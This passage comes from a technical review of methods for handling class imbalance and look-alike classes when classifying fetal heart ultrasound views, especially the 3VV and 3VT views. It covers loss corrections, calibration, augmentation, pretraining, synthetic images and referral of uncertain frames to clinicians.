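Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class, and $\gamma$ is usually 2. With $\gamma=2$, an image with $p=0.9$ contributes a hundredth of its ordinary loss, and one with $p=0.5$ contributes a quarter. Lin and colleagues introduced this loss in 2017 for detecting objects in photographs, where easy background regions vastly outnumber the objects.

The focal loss formula does not include class sizes. Suppose again that a share $q$ of some indistinguishable frames are 3VT. With $\gamma=2$, focal loss is lowest when the predicted 3VT probability is about 0.69 for $q=0.9$ and about 0.31 for $q=0.1$. Focal loss moves probabilities closer to one half but never past it, so a fully trained two-class classifier would give the same labels as before.

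Focal loss gives extra weight to frames that are hard to classify. In a look-alike pair, some of these frames are mislabelled or have a hidden trachea, so the network cannot learn the difference between the two classes from them.

### Margin losses

A margin loss makes the training task stricter by subtracting a margin from the correct class's score. The network has to get the image right with room to spare. In LDAM, which Cao and colleagues published in 2019, the margin is

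$$\Delta_c=\frac{C}{n_c^{1/4}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. At 10 to 1, the rare class gets a margin 1.8 times as large as the common one. The extra room is meant for new rare images that differ from the few in the training set, so this method is aimed at overfitting as well as at the threshold.

### Logit adjustment and retraining the last layer

Logit adjustment corrects the scores directly, using each class's share $\pi_c$ of the training images. Applied after training, it changes the score $z_c$ to $z_c-\tau\ln\pi_c$. With $\tau=1$ and a ratio of 10 to 1, this is the ln(10) correction from the example. Menon and colleagues described this version in 2021, along with one that adds $\tau\ln\pi_c$ to the scores during training and leaves it out afterwards. With $\tau=1$, the training version is the same as Balanced Softmax, which Ren and colleagues published in 2020.

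Kang and colleagues proposed in 2020 to train the whole network on the natural mix of classes, freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer with equal classes. The network still learns its features from the full variety of the dataset. Retraining can also improve how the last layer combines those features, which adjusting a threshold cannot do. It will not help if the features do not capture the trachea.

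### How the methods compare

*Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) tested most of these methods on photographs under one set-up. The table gives recall on two collections, one of objects (1,000 classes, imbalance ratio 256) and one of places (365 classes, imbalance ratio 996). Rare classes have fewer than 20 training images, and common ones more than 100.

| Method | Objects, common classes | Objects, rare classes | Objects, average | Places, average |
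|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 66.0% | 8.8% | 44.9% | 22.7% |
| Focal loss | 64.9% | 8.2% | 43.6% | 23.2% |
| LDAM | 64.4% | 25.6% | 50.7% | 21.2% |
| Retrained last layer | 61.9% | 27.0% | 49.5% | 27.7% |
| Logit adjustment after training | 61.4% | 28.2% | 50.3% | 29.2% |
| Logit adjustment in training | 62.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 29.4% |
| The same with tuned strength | 61.1% | 32.9% | 51.6% | 30.1% |

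Shifting the scores after training gave 5.4 of the 6.2 points that the standard training version gained on objects. The shift leaves the features unchanged, so much of the lost recall came from the thresholds. Focal loss did not help the rare object classes, which fits the calculation above. LDAM did well on objects, but on places it did worse than no correction.

The last row uses a stronger adjustment than theory recommends. For places, Zhu and colleagues chose the strength that gave the highest recall on the test images, so that row's lead of less than one point is probably somewhat inflated.

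Even the tuned version left the rare classes short of examples. In the tuning runs on places, the chosen correction strength gave a recall of 85% on training images and 25% on new ones for rare classes, compared with 82% and 35% for common classes. The correction removed the rare classes' disadvantage in training, but what the network learned about them carried over poorly to new images.

In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) combined two corrections. They trained a network with Balanced Softmax, then retrained its last layer on batches with equal numbers of images from each chosen class. On the places collection, accuracy on rare classes rose from 18.6% to 28.4%, while accuracy on common classes fell from 36.8% to 26.2%. On the objects collection, accuracy on rare classes rose by 6.9 points,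 but overall accuracy fell from 51.0% to 49.4%.

Part of this gain probably comes from correcting twice. The second stage used equal class sizes but kept the loss term that corrects for unequal ones. A perfectly trained classifier would then favour the rare class by as much as ordinary training favours the common one. In the example with $d=2$, this would give 98% recall for 3VT and 44% for 3VV.

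Terven and colleagues also tried adding artificial points near the boundary between each image's class and its closest competitor. On 100 classes of small photographs, this lowered rare-class accuracy from 25.1% to 20.7%. They suggest this happened because a rare class's closest competitor is often a common class, so the artificial points pulled the rare class towards it. The same could happen with artificial points between 3VT and 3VV.

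### Two recent tests on medical images

#### Equilibrium contrastive learning

In their study of February 2026, Roh and colleagues tried to improve the features themselves. As explained earlier, common classes do most of the pushing in contrastive learning. Equilibrium contrastive learning (ECL) counters this in three ways:

- It averages over the images of each class, so a large class pushes no harder than a small one. Each class also has a learned reference point, which counts as much as the average of its images.
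- An extra loss term aligns the last-layer weights with these reference points.
- The classifier is trained with logit adjustment.

ECL reached 87.3% accuracy on a set of 25,331 skin images in eight classes, the largest of which was 54 times the size of the smallest. The best of five other contrastive methods reached 85.7%. On 687 lung CT images in two classes, one about three times the size of the other, ECL reached 92.4%, compared with 80.2% for the next best method.

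Logit adjustment alone gave 79.2% on the CT images. Adding the other two parts raised this to 92.4%. It also increased the distance between the centres of the two classes' features from 0.52 to 1.61 (the maximum is 2), which moving a threshold could not do.

These scores may overstate performance on new patients. The CT images came from only 55 people, and Roh and colleagues split the skin images at random. Mohammad and colleagues warn that random splits of such skin image collections can put images of the same patient in both the training and test sets.

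Roh and colleagues report that the remaining rare-class errors fell mostly within a few similar pairs, and they attribute them to ambiguous images rather than a bias towards the common class. Their evidence comes from the skin images, since the CT task had only one pair. But imbalance does the most harm in similar pairs, so finding the errors there does not rule out imbalance as a cause. If most errors within a pair went from the rare class to the common one, a shifted threshold could still be part of the cause.

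#### Dynamic angular loss

The dynamic angular loss (DAL) that Mohammad and colleagues published in November 2026 combines class weights with a margin. It scores each class by the angle $\theta$ between the image's features and that class's weight vector. In training, the score of the correct class is $s\cos(\theta+m_c)$, where $s$ is a fixed scale. The margin $m_c$ ranges from zero for the most common class in a batch to 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, for the rarest. The class weights are also calculated from the class counts in each batch.

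They compared it with 11 other losses on four collections of skin, eye and gut images. The table shows results for a seven-class skin collection whose official test set shares no patients with the training set. The spread is the standard deviation of the class recalls divided by their mean, so lower values mean more even recall across classes.

| Measure | Cross-entropy | Class weights only | DAL |
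|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| Average recall | 60% | 68% | 73% |
| Recall, commonest class (67% of images) | 91% | 86% | 78% |
| Recall, rarest class (1.1% of images) | 39% | 67% | 81% |
| Spread of recall | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

DAL had the highest average recall on all four collections and the lowest spread on three. The spread has to be read with the average, because a classifier with 50% recall for every class would have a perfect spread of zero. Neither number shows which classes the classifier confuses.

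The margin adds little. Average recall on this collection was 73.5% with the full method and 72.4% with only the class weights and angle-based score. On another skin collection, adding the angle-based score and margin to losses without class weights lowered recall on rare classes.

These comparisons used photographs and other kinds of medical image, so the gains may not carry over to fetal heart views. Balanced sampling alone does not solve the problem for these views, since SonoNet was trained on balanced batches and still often confused the RVOT and the 3VV.

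### Memorised duplicates

Oversampling repeats the same few rare images, and a network can overfit by memorising them. Recall for the rare class is then much higher on the training images than on images from new fetuses. If copies also end up in the test set, this gap disappears and the test score is misleadingly high.

In *Improving Diagnostic Performance on Small and Imbalanced Datasets*, Hlali, Ben Yakhlef and El Hazzat (2025) balanced a set of retinal scans by joining three scans of the same disease into one image. The rarest disease had 22 scans, which can form 1,540 different groups of three. They made 1,540 combined images for every class, and accuracy rose from 85.9% to 99.7%.

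However, they divided the combined images, not the original scans, into training and validation sets. Each scan of the rarest disease appears in 210 combined images, so about 168 of these would be in the training set each time. The network was therefore almost certainly tested on scans it had been trained on. Splitting by patient before copying or combining any scans avoids this problem. The test was also easier than real use, because grouping three scans by disease requires knowing the diagnosis.

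### A training mix that differs from the clinic's

Classes are rarely equally common in practice. Zhu and colleagues give a general correction for moving from training shares $\pi_c$ to new shares $\hat\pi_c$: add $\ln(\hat\pi_c/\pi_c)$ to the score for each class $c$. This assumes that frames of each view look the same in the training data and the new data.

The UCSF data had 1.9 times as many 3VV frames as 3VT frames in training and 3.6 times as many in screening. Making the two classes equal in size would raise the 3VT score by 0.66 relative to 3VV, while matching the screening scans would lower it by 0.62. A team that balanced the classes because 3VT recall was low would therefore move away from the screening mix.

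The mismatch is much larger for non-target frames, which outnumbered 3VT frames 286 to 1 in the screening scans. If a classifier trained on equal classes gave a frame odds of 9 to 1 for 3VT against non-target, the real odds would be about 1 to 32. This failure shows up as good precision on the balanced test set but many false 3VT labels in ordinary scans.

### The case for leaving the probabilities alone

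Correcting for class imbalance in training can do more harm when clinicians use the predicted probability itself. Suppose a team trains a defect detector on equal numbers of healthy fetuses and fetuses with severe heart defects, which affect about 3 in 1,000. If the detector gives a probability of 50%, the real risk in routine screening is about 0.3%. At 90%, the real risk is still under 3%. A doctor who gave parents the detector's probability would badly mislead them. Yet balancing the classes may not improve how well the detector ranks fetuses by risk, which is what the AUC measures.

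The alternative is to train on the natural mix and choose the threshold by cost. If a missed 3VT costs $C_M$ and a false 3VT costs $C_F$, the cheapest rule for the pair is to label a frame 3VT when its probability is above

$$\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}$$

If missing a 3VT is ten times as harmful as mislabeling a 3VV as a 3VT, the program should label an image 3VT when the probability of 3VT is above 1/11, or about 9%. This gives the same labels as subtracting ln(10) from the 3VV score, but it leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. With more than two views, the program can choose the label with the lowest expected harm.

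Comparing the harm from each type of error may also show that the usual correction is in the wrong direction. In a completeness check, missing one 3VT frame may do little harm if the scan contains others, while a false 3VT label can hide a missing view. If a false label is twice as harmful as a missed frame, the threshold for labelling a frame 3VT should rise to 67%, which lowers 3VT recall.

This argument depends on the probabilities being accurate, which those from neural networks often are not, so the team should check their calibration on new fetuses. Class weights and logit adjustment distort the odds by a known factor, which the team can divide out afterwards. Focal loss and margins distort probabilities in ways that this division does not correct.

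Changing the threshold also doesn't improve the features a model has learned, so it cannot replace a correction that does. But in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, standard logit adjustment did only slightly better when applied during training than when applied afterwards. The gain was 0.8 points on images of objects and 0.2 points on images of places, and the two versions were about equal on plant and animal photographs. When imbalance is the only problem, trying the threshold first usually has little downside.

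### Choosing a correction

The safest start is an ordinary loss and the natural mix, with a separate set of fetuses for checking the errors. What to do next depends on the cause:

- If moving the threshold brings both recalls to an acceptable level, keep the ordinary loss and set the threshold by cost.
- If the network has overfitted the rare view, collect that view from more fetuses. Contrastive training such as ECL, or a margin combined with class weights, is worth testing in the meantime. Repeating the same frames is not.
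- If the errors point to minority collapse, try class weights or logit adjustment during training, with a weaker penalty on large weights. Retraining only the last layer can work if the features of those views still differ.
- If the frames do not show the difference, none of these methods can supply it. The classifier needs better images or evidence from the rest of the sweep.

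## Giving the classifier information that separates two views

A classifier needs more usable evidence to raise recall for both views. Reweighting and moving the threshold do not provide it, but extra video frames can show what a single frame lacks. Pretraining, augmentation (adding altered copies of training images) and synthetic images can only help a network use what a frame already shows, so they do not help when a shadow hides the trachea.

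### Neighbouring frames in a video

A shadow that covers the trachea in one frame may have moved a few frames later. Suppose a classifier averages the single measurement from the earlier example over $n$ frames, and the noise in any two frames of the clip has a correlation of $c$. The distance between the views then grows from $d$ to

$$d\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}}$$

With $d=2$, ten frames and $c=0.5$, the distance becomes 2.7. At a ratio of 10 to 1, recall for 3VT rises from 44% to 69%, and recall for 3VV stays at about 98%. If the noise were unrelated from frame to frame, 3VT recall would be above 99%. But with $c=0.5$ the distance can't exceed about 2.8, however long the clip, so a few frames from different moments help more than many adjacent ones.

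The main fetal example, Temporal Prompt Alignment (*TPA*; Taratynova, Almsouti and colleagues, 2025), sorts clips by heart defect, not by view. It uses FetalCLIP, a network pretrained on fetal ultrasound images and their captions, to turn each frame of a 4CV clip into 768 numbers. A second network combines these into one description of the clip, which TPA compares with an encoded sentence for each diagnosis. The model is trained to match each clip to the correct sentence more closely than to any other, by a set margin.

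In separating normal from abnormal hearts, a network that classified each frame separately and took the maximum over the clip had an F1 score of 74.0%. The best existing method of combining frames scored 84.8%, and the new method scored 85.4%. The frame-by-frame classifier also used the whole clip, so the gain came from how the other networks combined the frames. One network that combined neighbouring frames scored only 74.1%, so combining them does not always help.

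The closest pair to look-alikes in this study is a hole between the ventricles and an atrioventricular septal defect, a larger hole at the centre of the heart. With these two defects and normal hearts as the classes, the F1 scores were 54.0% and 59.6% for the defects and 88.7% for normal hearts. The effect of video on this pair is unknown because every model in that comparison used video, and Taratynova and colleagues do not report how often each defect was mistaken for the other.

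Studies of view classification after birth give mixed results on whether video helps. *Temporal Feature Weaving for Neonatal Echocardiographic Viewpoint Video Classification* (2025) reports a 4.53% gain in F1 over single images for newborns' hearts, but gives only the average over 16 views. In *EV9V*, a video model found 86.7% of adult five-chamber clips, compared with 71.7% for another network, but its precision was lower and its gain in F1 was within the spread between training runs. A review, *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, describes an adult study in which video did not help. On bedside scans, a network for single images reached 98.4% accuracy and one for clips reached 95.0%.

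None of these studies compares 3VV with 3VT. A video model could also learn that the 3VT comes after the 3VV in the sweep, which would help it label a shadowed frame. But a completeness check might then record a 3VT in a scan that never showed the trachea or the arches clearly.

### Augmentation based on anatomy

Conventional augmentation randomly rotates, shifts, zooms or blurs the training images without regard to anatomy. Blurring could erase a trachea that is only a few pixels wide.

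Athalye and Arnaout tried an alternative on the UCSF images. A program cuts the fetal chest out of one image, rotates it and pastes it in place of the chest in another. The new image keeps the label of the pasted chest, which stays correct because the structures that define the heart views lie inside the chest. The surrounding limbs and umbilical cord no longer help to predict the label, which removes a possible shortcut, but the method adds no new 3VT hearts.

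The first version that created these images during training gave the network a new shortcut. The program could cut and paste at least 85% of the images of each target view but only 41% of the non-target images, many of which show no chest. The network then labelled too many test frames non-target, probably because an unaltered image had become a sign of that class. Athalye and Arnaout fixed this by using a similar proportion of altered images in every class, and did the same for conventional augmentation. The table compares the two methods after this change.

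| View and test set | Recall, conventional | Recall, cut-and-paste | Precision, conventional | Precision, cut-and-paste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3VT, screening scans | 46% | 49% | 65% | 74% |
| 3VV, screening scans | 69% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| 3VT, specialist scans | 69% | 64% | 62% | 73% |
| 3VV, specialist scans | 72% | 75% | 91% | 86% |

On the balanced screening set, cut-and-paste improved 3VV recall and 3VT precision, but 3VT recall barely changed. By the same calculation as before, the highest possible rate of 3VV frames labelled as 3VT fell from 25% to 17%. The highest possible rate of the reverse error rose from 27% to 31%, so these figures do not show that the network mislabelled fewer 3VT frames as 3VV.

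The network improved more clearly at rejecting irrelevant frames. It mislabelled 626 of the 3,390 non-target frames as target views, down from 779. The overall F-score on screening scans rose from 72.4% to 74.6%, still below the original UCSF model's 79.3%.

In another experiment, the researchers made the pasted images in advance and used them for 90% of the training set. The whole set drew on only 13% of the original images, yet the network did about as well as the original model. Therefore, many of the original frames were probably near-duplicates.

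### Pretraining on ultrasound

A network usually starts training with weights learned from everyday photographs. Megahed and colleagues instead started from USF-MAE, a network pretrained on more than 370,000 unlabelled ultrasound images of many organs. The pretraining program divides each image into 196 squares, hides a quarter of them and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. The researchers then trained the network further on labelled heart views.

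The dataset had 6,720 first-trimester images in five classes: the aorta, blood flow in the four-chamber view, the crossing of the great arteries, the V formed by the arches, and everything else. USF-MAE, which was pretrained on ultrasound, labelled 90.6% of the test images correctly. The best network pretrained on photographs, ResNet-18, reached 88.5%. A fairer comparison is with a photograph-pretrained network of the same general design as USF-MAE. It reached 87.2%, which suggests that pretraining on ultrasound added about three percentage points.

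The study's tables give only average results. Most of the remaining errors were between related views and the "everything else" class, and the crossing of the arteries was the hardest view. The researchers describe the V class as covering both the arches and the three-vessel view, with no separate class for either, so the results cannot show whether pretraining helps distinguish 3VV from 3VT.

This kind of pretraining may do little to help the network learn tiny structures. The loss averages the error over all the hidden pixels, so a network that reconstructs the vessels well but omits the trachea still has a low loss. It would still have to learn to use the trachea during later training on labelled frames.

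The kind of pretraining matters as well as the kind of image. In *Benchmarking Ultrasound Foundation Models for Fetal Plane Classification*, Barrientos, Du and Dvornek (2026) compared four ultrasound networks with three pretrained on photographs. They trained each one in two ways, adjusting either all its weights or only the last layer. The table gives the average F1 score on 5,271 Spanish test images.

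| Network | Pretraining | All weights | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| USFM | 2.2 million ultrasound images | 94.8% | 89.9% |
| FetalCLIP | 207,943 fetal images with captions | 72.7% | 92.6% |
| MOFO | 7,039 ultrasound images | 90.5% | 44.9% |
| UltraSAM | 280,000 ultrasound images | 62.5% | 11.1% |
| ResNet50 | Photographs | 94.0% | 73.2% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Photographs | 93.7% | 79.5% |
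| DINOv3 | Photographs | 60.6% | 76.1% |

When all the weights were trained, the best network pretrained on ultrasound beat the best one pretrained on photographs by less than one point. When only the last layer was trained, FetalCLIP and USFM were far ahead. MOFO and UltraSAM had been trained to outline organs, which apparently transferred poorly to classifying planes. FetalCLIP's large drop when all its weights were trained might be partly due to the training settings, since every network started with the same learning rate.

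The six classes were the abdomen, brain, femur, chest, cervix and everything else. A network could score highly on this test without being able to tell one heart view from another, so the results are weak evidence for choosing a network to separate 3VV from 3VT. Training only the last layer is also risky for this pair, because that layer cannot recover details that the frozen features leave out.

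### Extra unlabelled scans

Semi-supervised learning trains on labelled and unlabelled images together. Tan, Au and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised Learning of Fetal Anatomy from Ultrasound*, used a consistency loss, which works as follows for an unlabelled image:

1. The network predicts the probability of each class.
2. If the highest probability is below a threshold, such as 0.75, the program skips the image.
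3. Otherwise, the program rotates, crops or otherwise alters a copy of the image.
4. Training moves the prediction for the copy towards a slightly more confident version of the first prediction.

The consistency loss tends to push the boundary between classes into regions with few images. This works well for separating femur images from brain images, because there is a clear gap between them. The 3VV and the 3VT blend into each other, so there may be no such gap. If the network favours 3VV for a blurred 3VT frame, the loss can reinforce the mistake.

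Tan and colleagues tested this with the SonoNet network on 13 anatomical classes, four of them heart views, with 20 labelled images per class. Percentage accuracy for distinct classes such as the brain, femur, kidney and lips rose from the mid-80s to the mid-90s, but the network confused the four heart views with one another more often.

Their results table shows how large the effect was. They calculated accuracy twice, and the second time they counted a heart view as correct even if it was labelled as a different heart view. The difference between the two accuracies is the share of images in which one heart view was mistaken for another.

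| Training | Confidence threshold for heart views | Accuracy | Accuracy with heart views merged | Errors between heart views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | None | 72.0% | 86.8% | 14.8% |
| Semi-supervised | 0.75 | 72.0% | 91.5% | 19.5% |
| Semi-supervised | 0.25 | 75.4% | 93.6% | 18.2% |

With a confidence threshold of 0.75, the network improved only at telling the heart from other anatomy. Lowering the threshold for heart views to 0.25 raised accuracy, because a network that divides its confidence among four similar views rarely reaches 0.75 for any of them. The network still confused heart views with one another more often than it did with labelled images alone. Some of these errors may involve heart frames that the first network had mistaken for another part of the body.

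When a background class was added, semi-supervised training usually performed worse than training on the labelled images alone. This is a serious problem for screening scans, in which most frames show no standard view. The same problem could arise with adult hearts. *InterLUDE* (2024) describes a test collection whose unlabelled scans probably include views missing from the labelled set. A consistency loss could train a network to assign those views confidently to the wrong class.

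Pretraining on unlabelled scans is safer, since the network does not have to guess a view for each frame. In *Leveraging Self-Supervised Learning for Fetal Cardiac Planes Classification using Ultrasound Scan Videos*, Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) pretrained networks on 1,349 fetal scan videos. Their best method raised F1 by 12% over pretraining on photographs when only 1% of the training images (about 170) had labels. With all 17,209 labels, the difference was marginal.

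Adjacent video frames add little variety, so taking fewer frames from each video often improved the features, until too few frames remained. A hospital with little storage could therefore keep a few frames from many fetuses instead of whole videos from a few. However, Benjamin and colleagues put 3VV and 3VT in one class, so their gain may have come only from the distinct classes, as in the 2019 study.

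### Separating the easy groups first

A two-stage classifier first makes an easy distinction, such as heart against everything else, and then uses a separate output to tell the look-alikes apart. This can help because the easy, common classes can dominate the loss in a single-stage classifier, so its shared features may never capture the small difference between the look-alikes. In a perfectly trained network the second stage should make no difference, since the log-odds of two classes do not depend on the other classes.

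*Towards Whole-Study Screening for Congenital Heart Disease in Fetal Ultrasound*, published in September 2026, tested this on the severity of heart defects. Critical defects are those that need surgery or a catheter procedure soon after birth. In the comparison mentioned earlier, the two-stage version had one output to distinguish healthy hearts from those with defects and another to distinguish non-critical defects from critical ones.

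Three features of its training helped the program learn the harder distinction, whether a defect is critical. Healthy cases had no effect on the severity output. The program averaged the severity loss over the affected cases only, so adding healthy cases did not dilute it. It also gave this loss twice the weight of the first loss. The program calculates the probability of a critical defect by multiplying the probability of any defect by the probability that a defect, if present, is critical.

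| Measure | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Non-critical defects found | 18.8% | 68.8% |
| Critical defects found | 84.6% | 92.3% |
| AUC for critical against non-critical | 0.303 | 0.841 |

The two-stage model correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy fetuses. Its higher AUC means it ranked defects by severity better, which moving a threshold could not have achieved. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of the second stage from that of the extra weight, and the team also fitted a severity threshold on a validation set.

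The number of cases is also unclear. The internal test set had 105 healthy and 72 affected fetuses, but the percentages do not fit those totals, so the team may have used a smaller group. The percentages fit a group with as few as 13 critical cases, in addition to the 16 non-critical cases inferred earlier. If there were only 13, the improvement for critical defects would amount to one fetus.

The rest of the system does not need to tell the look-alike views apart. It pretrains a network by hiding 70% of each image, using 369,846 frames from 1,650 fetuses. A filter then keeps every frame that shows any of the five heart views, without identifying which one. A third network combines the kept frames to give one diagnosis for the fetus. Because the detector does not label views, it cannot confuse 3VV with 3VT, but it also cannot check whether a scan contains both.

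This system had an AUC of 0.985 for detecting defects on the internal test set, or 0.958 without the filter. The team's reproduction of the 2021 UCSF system reached 0.861. Some of the new system's advantage may come from recognising the source of the images, because two public collections supplied 341 of the 512 healthy cases and no defects, while hospitals in Nebraska supplied all but one of the defects.

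On 790 cases from another institution, the AUC was 0.513, no better than chance. The team then retrained the system with the new images, but not their diagnoses, so that its features varied in the same way on the old and new images. This raised the AUC to 0.944. The system appears to have adapted to the same cases it was tested on, and only 23 of them had defects, so the result may not hold for later patients.

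For view classification, the second stage could be trained only on 3VV and 3VT frames, but any 3VT frame that the first stage rejected would never reach it. If the first stage passed 90% of 3VT frames and the second recognised 80% of those, overall recall would be 72%. At UCSF, a better second stage would not have recovered the many 3VT frames that received a label other than 3VT or 3VV.

### Synthetic images of the rare class

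Image generators can produce more examples of a rare class. *Enhancing Fetal Plane Classification Accuracy with Data Augmentation Using Diffusion Models* (2025) generated 60,000 fetal images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. Six classifiers were more accurate when trained first on these images and then on real ones than when trained on real images alone. The paper reports the gain in overall accuracy, not for any pair of heart views.

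A generator may omit the detail that separates two views. If it draws a convincing chest without the trachea and the program labels the image 3VT, the classifier gets another 3VV image with the wrong label.

In *Pos4CHD*, Xuan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to control this by starting from a map that outlines 14 structures in a normal 4CV image. They altered the map to imitate a defect, such as a gap in the wall between the ventricles, and used a diffusion model to turn the altered map into an ultrasound image. They trained the diffusion model only on normal hearts.

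They used the synthetic images to train a program that finds holes between the ventricles. The real training set had 760 normal images and 28 with a hole. The score in the table is average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. A hole counts as found if the program's box overlaps the clinician's enough.

| Training images | Average precision for the hole |
|---|---|
| Real only | 73.3% |
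| Real and unfiltered synthetic | 70.4% |
| Real and synthetic, after clinicians removed poor images | 76.0% |
| The same, with more varied maps | 80.4% |

Unfiltered images made the program worse. The filtering kept 276 of the 417 generated images, or about two-thirds. It kept only 26.4% of the images from ControlNet, an existing generator.

In another experiment, a classifier was trained to recognise Ebstein's anomaly, in which one of the heart's valves sits too low, using real images of normal hearts and synthetic images of abnormal ones. It found only 42.9% of real cases, while a classifier trained only on synthetic images found 92.7%. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the first classifier had learned a shortcut, telling real images from synthetic ones, which would explain why it called so many real abnormal hearts normal.

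Six clinicians did no better than guessing at telling the synthetic images from real ones (46.4% correct, compared with 50% by chance). Images that look real to experts can still contain a pattern that a network detects. The test for Ebstein's anomaly included abnormal images from only five patients, so the exact recall is uncertain.

The same precaution applies to 3VV and 3VT, so both classes need the same share of synthetic images. Someone also has to check the trachea in each generated 3VT image, because an automatic check of overall anatomy could miss its absence. For another task, Xuan and colleagues kept images whose structures matched the map with a score above 80%. If such a score is an average over 14 structures, an image with 13 perfect structures and one missing would score 93% and pass.

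### Testing whether the model uses the structure

Better recall does not prove that a classifier has learned to use the trachea. A masking test checks this directly:

1. Clinicians outline the trachea in 3VT frames from fetuses that played no part in training.
2. A program covers the trachea with texture like that of the surrounding tissue. A black square would be a poor cover, since the network has never encountered one there.
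3. The researchers measure how far the log-odds of 3VT against 3VV fall.
4. They repeat the test with a patch of the same size elsewhere in the chest.

In the earlier example, a sharp trachea added 4.6 to the log-odds. If the classifier relies on the trachea, covering it should remove most of that increase, and covering the other patch should change little. The meeting point of the two arches also identifies the 3VT, so a small drop does not always mean the classifier is using a shortcut. The researchers should cover the trachea alone, the meeting point alone, and then both. If the classifier still recognises the 3VT with both covered, it may be using the background or the zoom.

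A simple test for shortcuts is to cover the whole heart and leave the background visible. If the classifier still separates 3VV from 3VT better than chance, it must be using something other than the heart.

The reverse test adds the trachea to an image. An editor like the one in *Pos4CHD* could produce two versions of the same image that differ only in whether the trachea is present. The classifier should assign a higher probability to 3VT when it is. Clinicians would need to confirm that nothing else changed.

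Heat maps are quicker but less precise. Benjamin and colleagues painted over the operators' on-screen marks before training, then used heat maps to check that a network responded to the heart instead of the painted areas. The maps are often as coarse as 7 by 7 squares, so they can show that a network used the upper chest but not whether it used the trachea or the vessel beside it. *Impact of Simulated Artifacts on the Classification Performance of Apical Views* uses a related test on classifiers of adult heart views, adding artificial faults to the images.

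Researchers should also test whether a video classifier uses neighbouring frames. They can replace every frame of a clip with a copy of one frame in which the trachea is hidden. If the classifier does just as well as on the original clip, it is not using the neighbouring frames.

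## Referring uncertain images to a clinician

When a frame doesn't show the features that separate 3VV from 3VT, a deferral rule can send it to a clinician instead of using the classifier's label. This helps only if the model's probabilities indicate which images it is likely to misclassify, and if the clinician labels the referred images more accurately than the model would have.

### Calibrating the probabilities

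A model is well calibrated if, among the frames it labels with 80% probability, about 80% of the labels are right. Neural networks are often overconfident, and class weights or balanced sampling distort their probabilities further.

The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling:

1. Set aside labelled frames from fetuses that played no part in training.
2. Divide every class score by the same number, the temperature $T$, before applying the softmax.
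3. Choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on these frames, without changing the network's weights.
4. Use this $T$ for all new frames.

The frame in the first softmax example had probabilities of 64% for 3VV and 23% for 3VT. With $T=2$ these become 40% and 24%, and each of the other four classes gets 9%. The label is still 3VV, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes their order.

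The expected calibration error measures the remaining mismatch between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. To calculate it, researchers group frames by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of frames in its group.

A classifier can have a low overall calibration error and still be badly calibrated on a pair of look-alike classes. Suppose it gives its chosen label a probability of 95% on every frame in a 1,000-frame test. If it is right on 97% of 900 easy frames and 77% of 100 look-alike frames, its overall accuracy is 95% and its calibration error is zero. But it gets 23% of the look-alike frames wrong, when its stated probability implies 5%.

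Checking calibration on the pair itself means taking the frames that are truly 3VV or 3VT and dividing each one's 3VT probability by the sum of its 3VV and 3VT probabilities. When the frames are grouped by this value, the average in each group should match the share of its frames that are truly 3VT. If the classifier learned the wrong prior, temperature scaling won't fix it, because it never changes which of the two views has the higher score. Correcting the prior requires adding a constant to the log-odds, fitted on frames with the clinic's own mix of views.

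### Setting the threshold

Suppose an error costs $C_E$, a review costs $C_R$, and the clinician is always right. If the model's top view has probability $p$, referral is cheaper when

$$p<1-\frac{C_R}{C_E}$$

If an error is five times as costly as a review, the program should refer every frame below 80%.

Missing a 3VT view and labeling another view as 3VT may not be equally bad. If a miss is as bad as 5 clinician reviews and a false label is as bad as 10, the program should refer frames with a 3VT probability between 20% and 90%.

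The table applies several thresholds to the bell-curve example with equal classes and $d=2$.

| Refer below | Share referred | Error on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| No referral | 0% | 16% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 80% | 33% | 7% |
| 90% | 52% | 4% |
| 95% | 67% | 2% |

At a threshold of 80%, a third of the images from the two look-alike views go to a clinician, and the error on the rest falls from 16% to about 7%. A team should measure this trade-off for each view on new fetuses before choosing a threshold.

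With ten 3VV frames for every 3VT frame, the 80% rule has even better overall figures, referring only 11% of frames with an error of 3% on the rest. But the classifier labels 29% of 3VT frames as 3VV with a probability of at least 80%, and it mislabels about 60% of the 3VT frames it does not refer. Better calibration would not help, because the probabilities in this example are already perfectly calibrated. Starting referral at a 3VT probability of 5% instead of 20% would cut the missed 3VT frames from 29% to 9%, but raise the share of 3VV frames referred from 7% to 25%.

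### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction lets a classifier return several views, such as "3VV or 3VT", instead of one. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes the standard method. For sets that contain the true view 95% of the time, it works like this:

1. Take $n$ labelled frames that were not used in training, ideally one per fetus.
2. For each frame, calculate $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the true view.
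3. Sort these values from lowest to highest. The cutoff is the value at position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. For a new frame, return every view whose $1-p$ is no higher than the cutoff.

With a cutoff of 0.8, the set includes every view with a probability of at least 20%. The frame with 64% for 3VV and 23% for 3VT would therefore get both labels, and the program could refer it.

The 95% guarantee holds even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated, provided the new frames come from the same source as the calibration frames. But it applies only to the average over all classes, as *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes. In the example with $d=2$ and a ratio of 10 to 1, sets with 95% average coverage contain the true view for 99% of 3VV frames but only 53% of 3VT frames.

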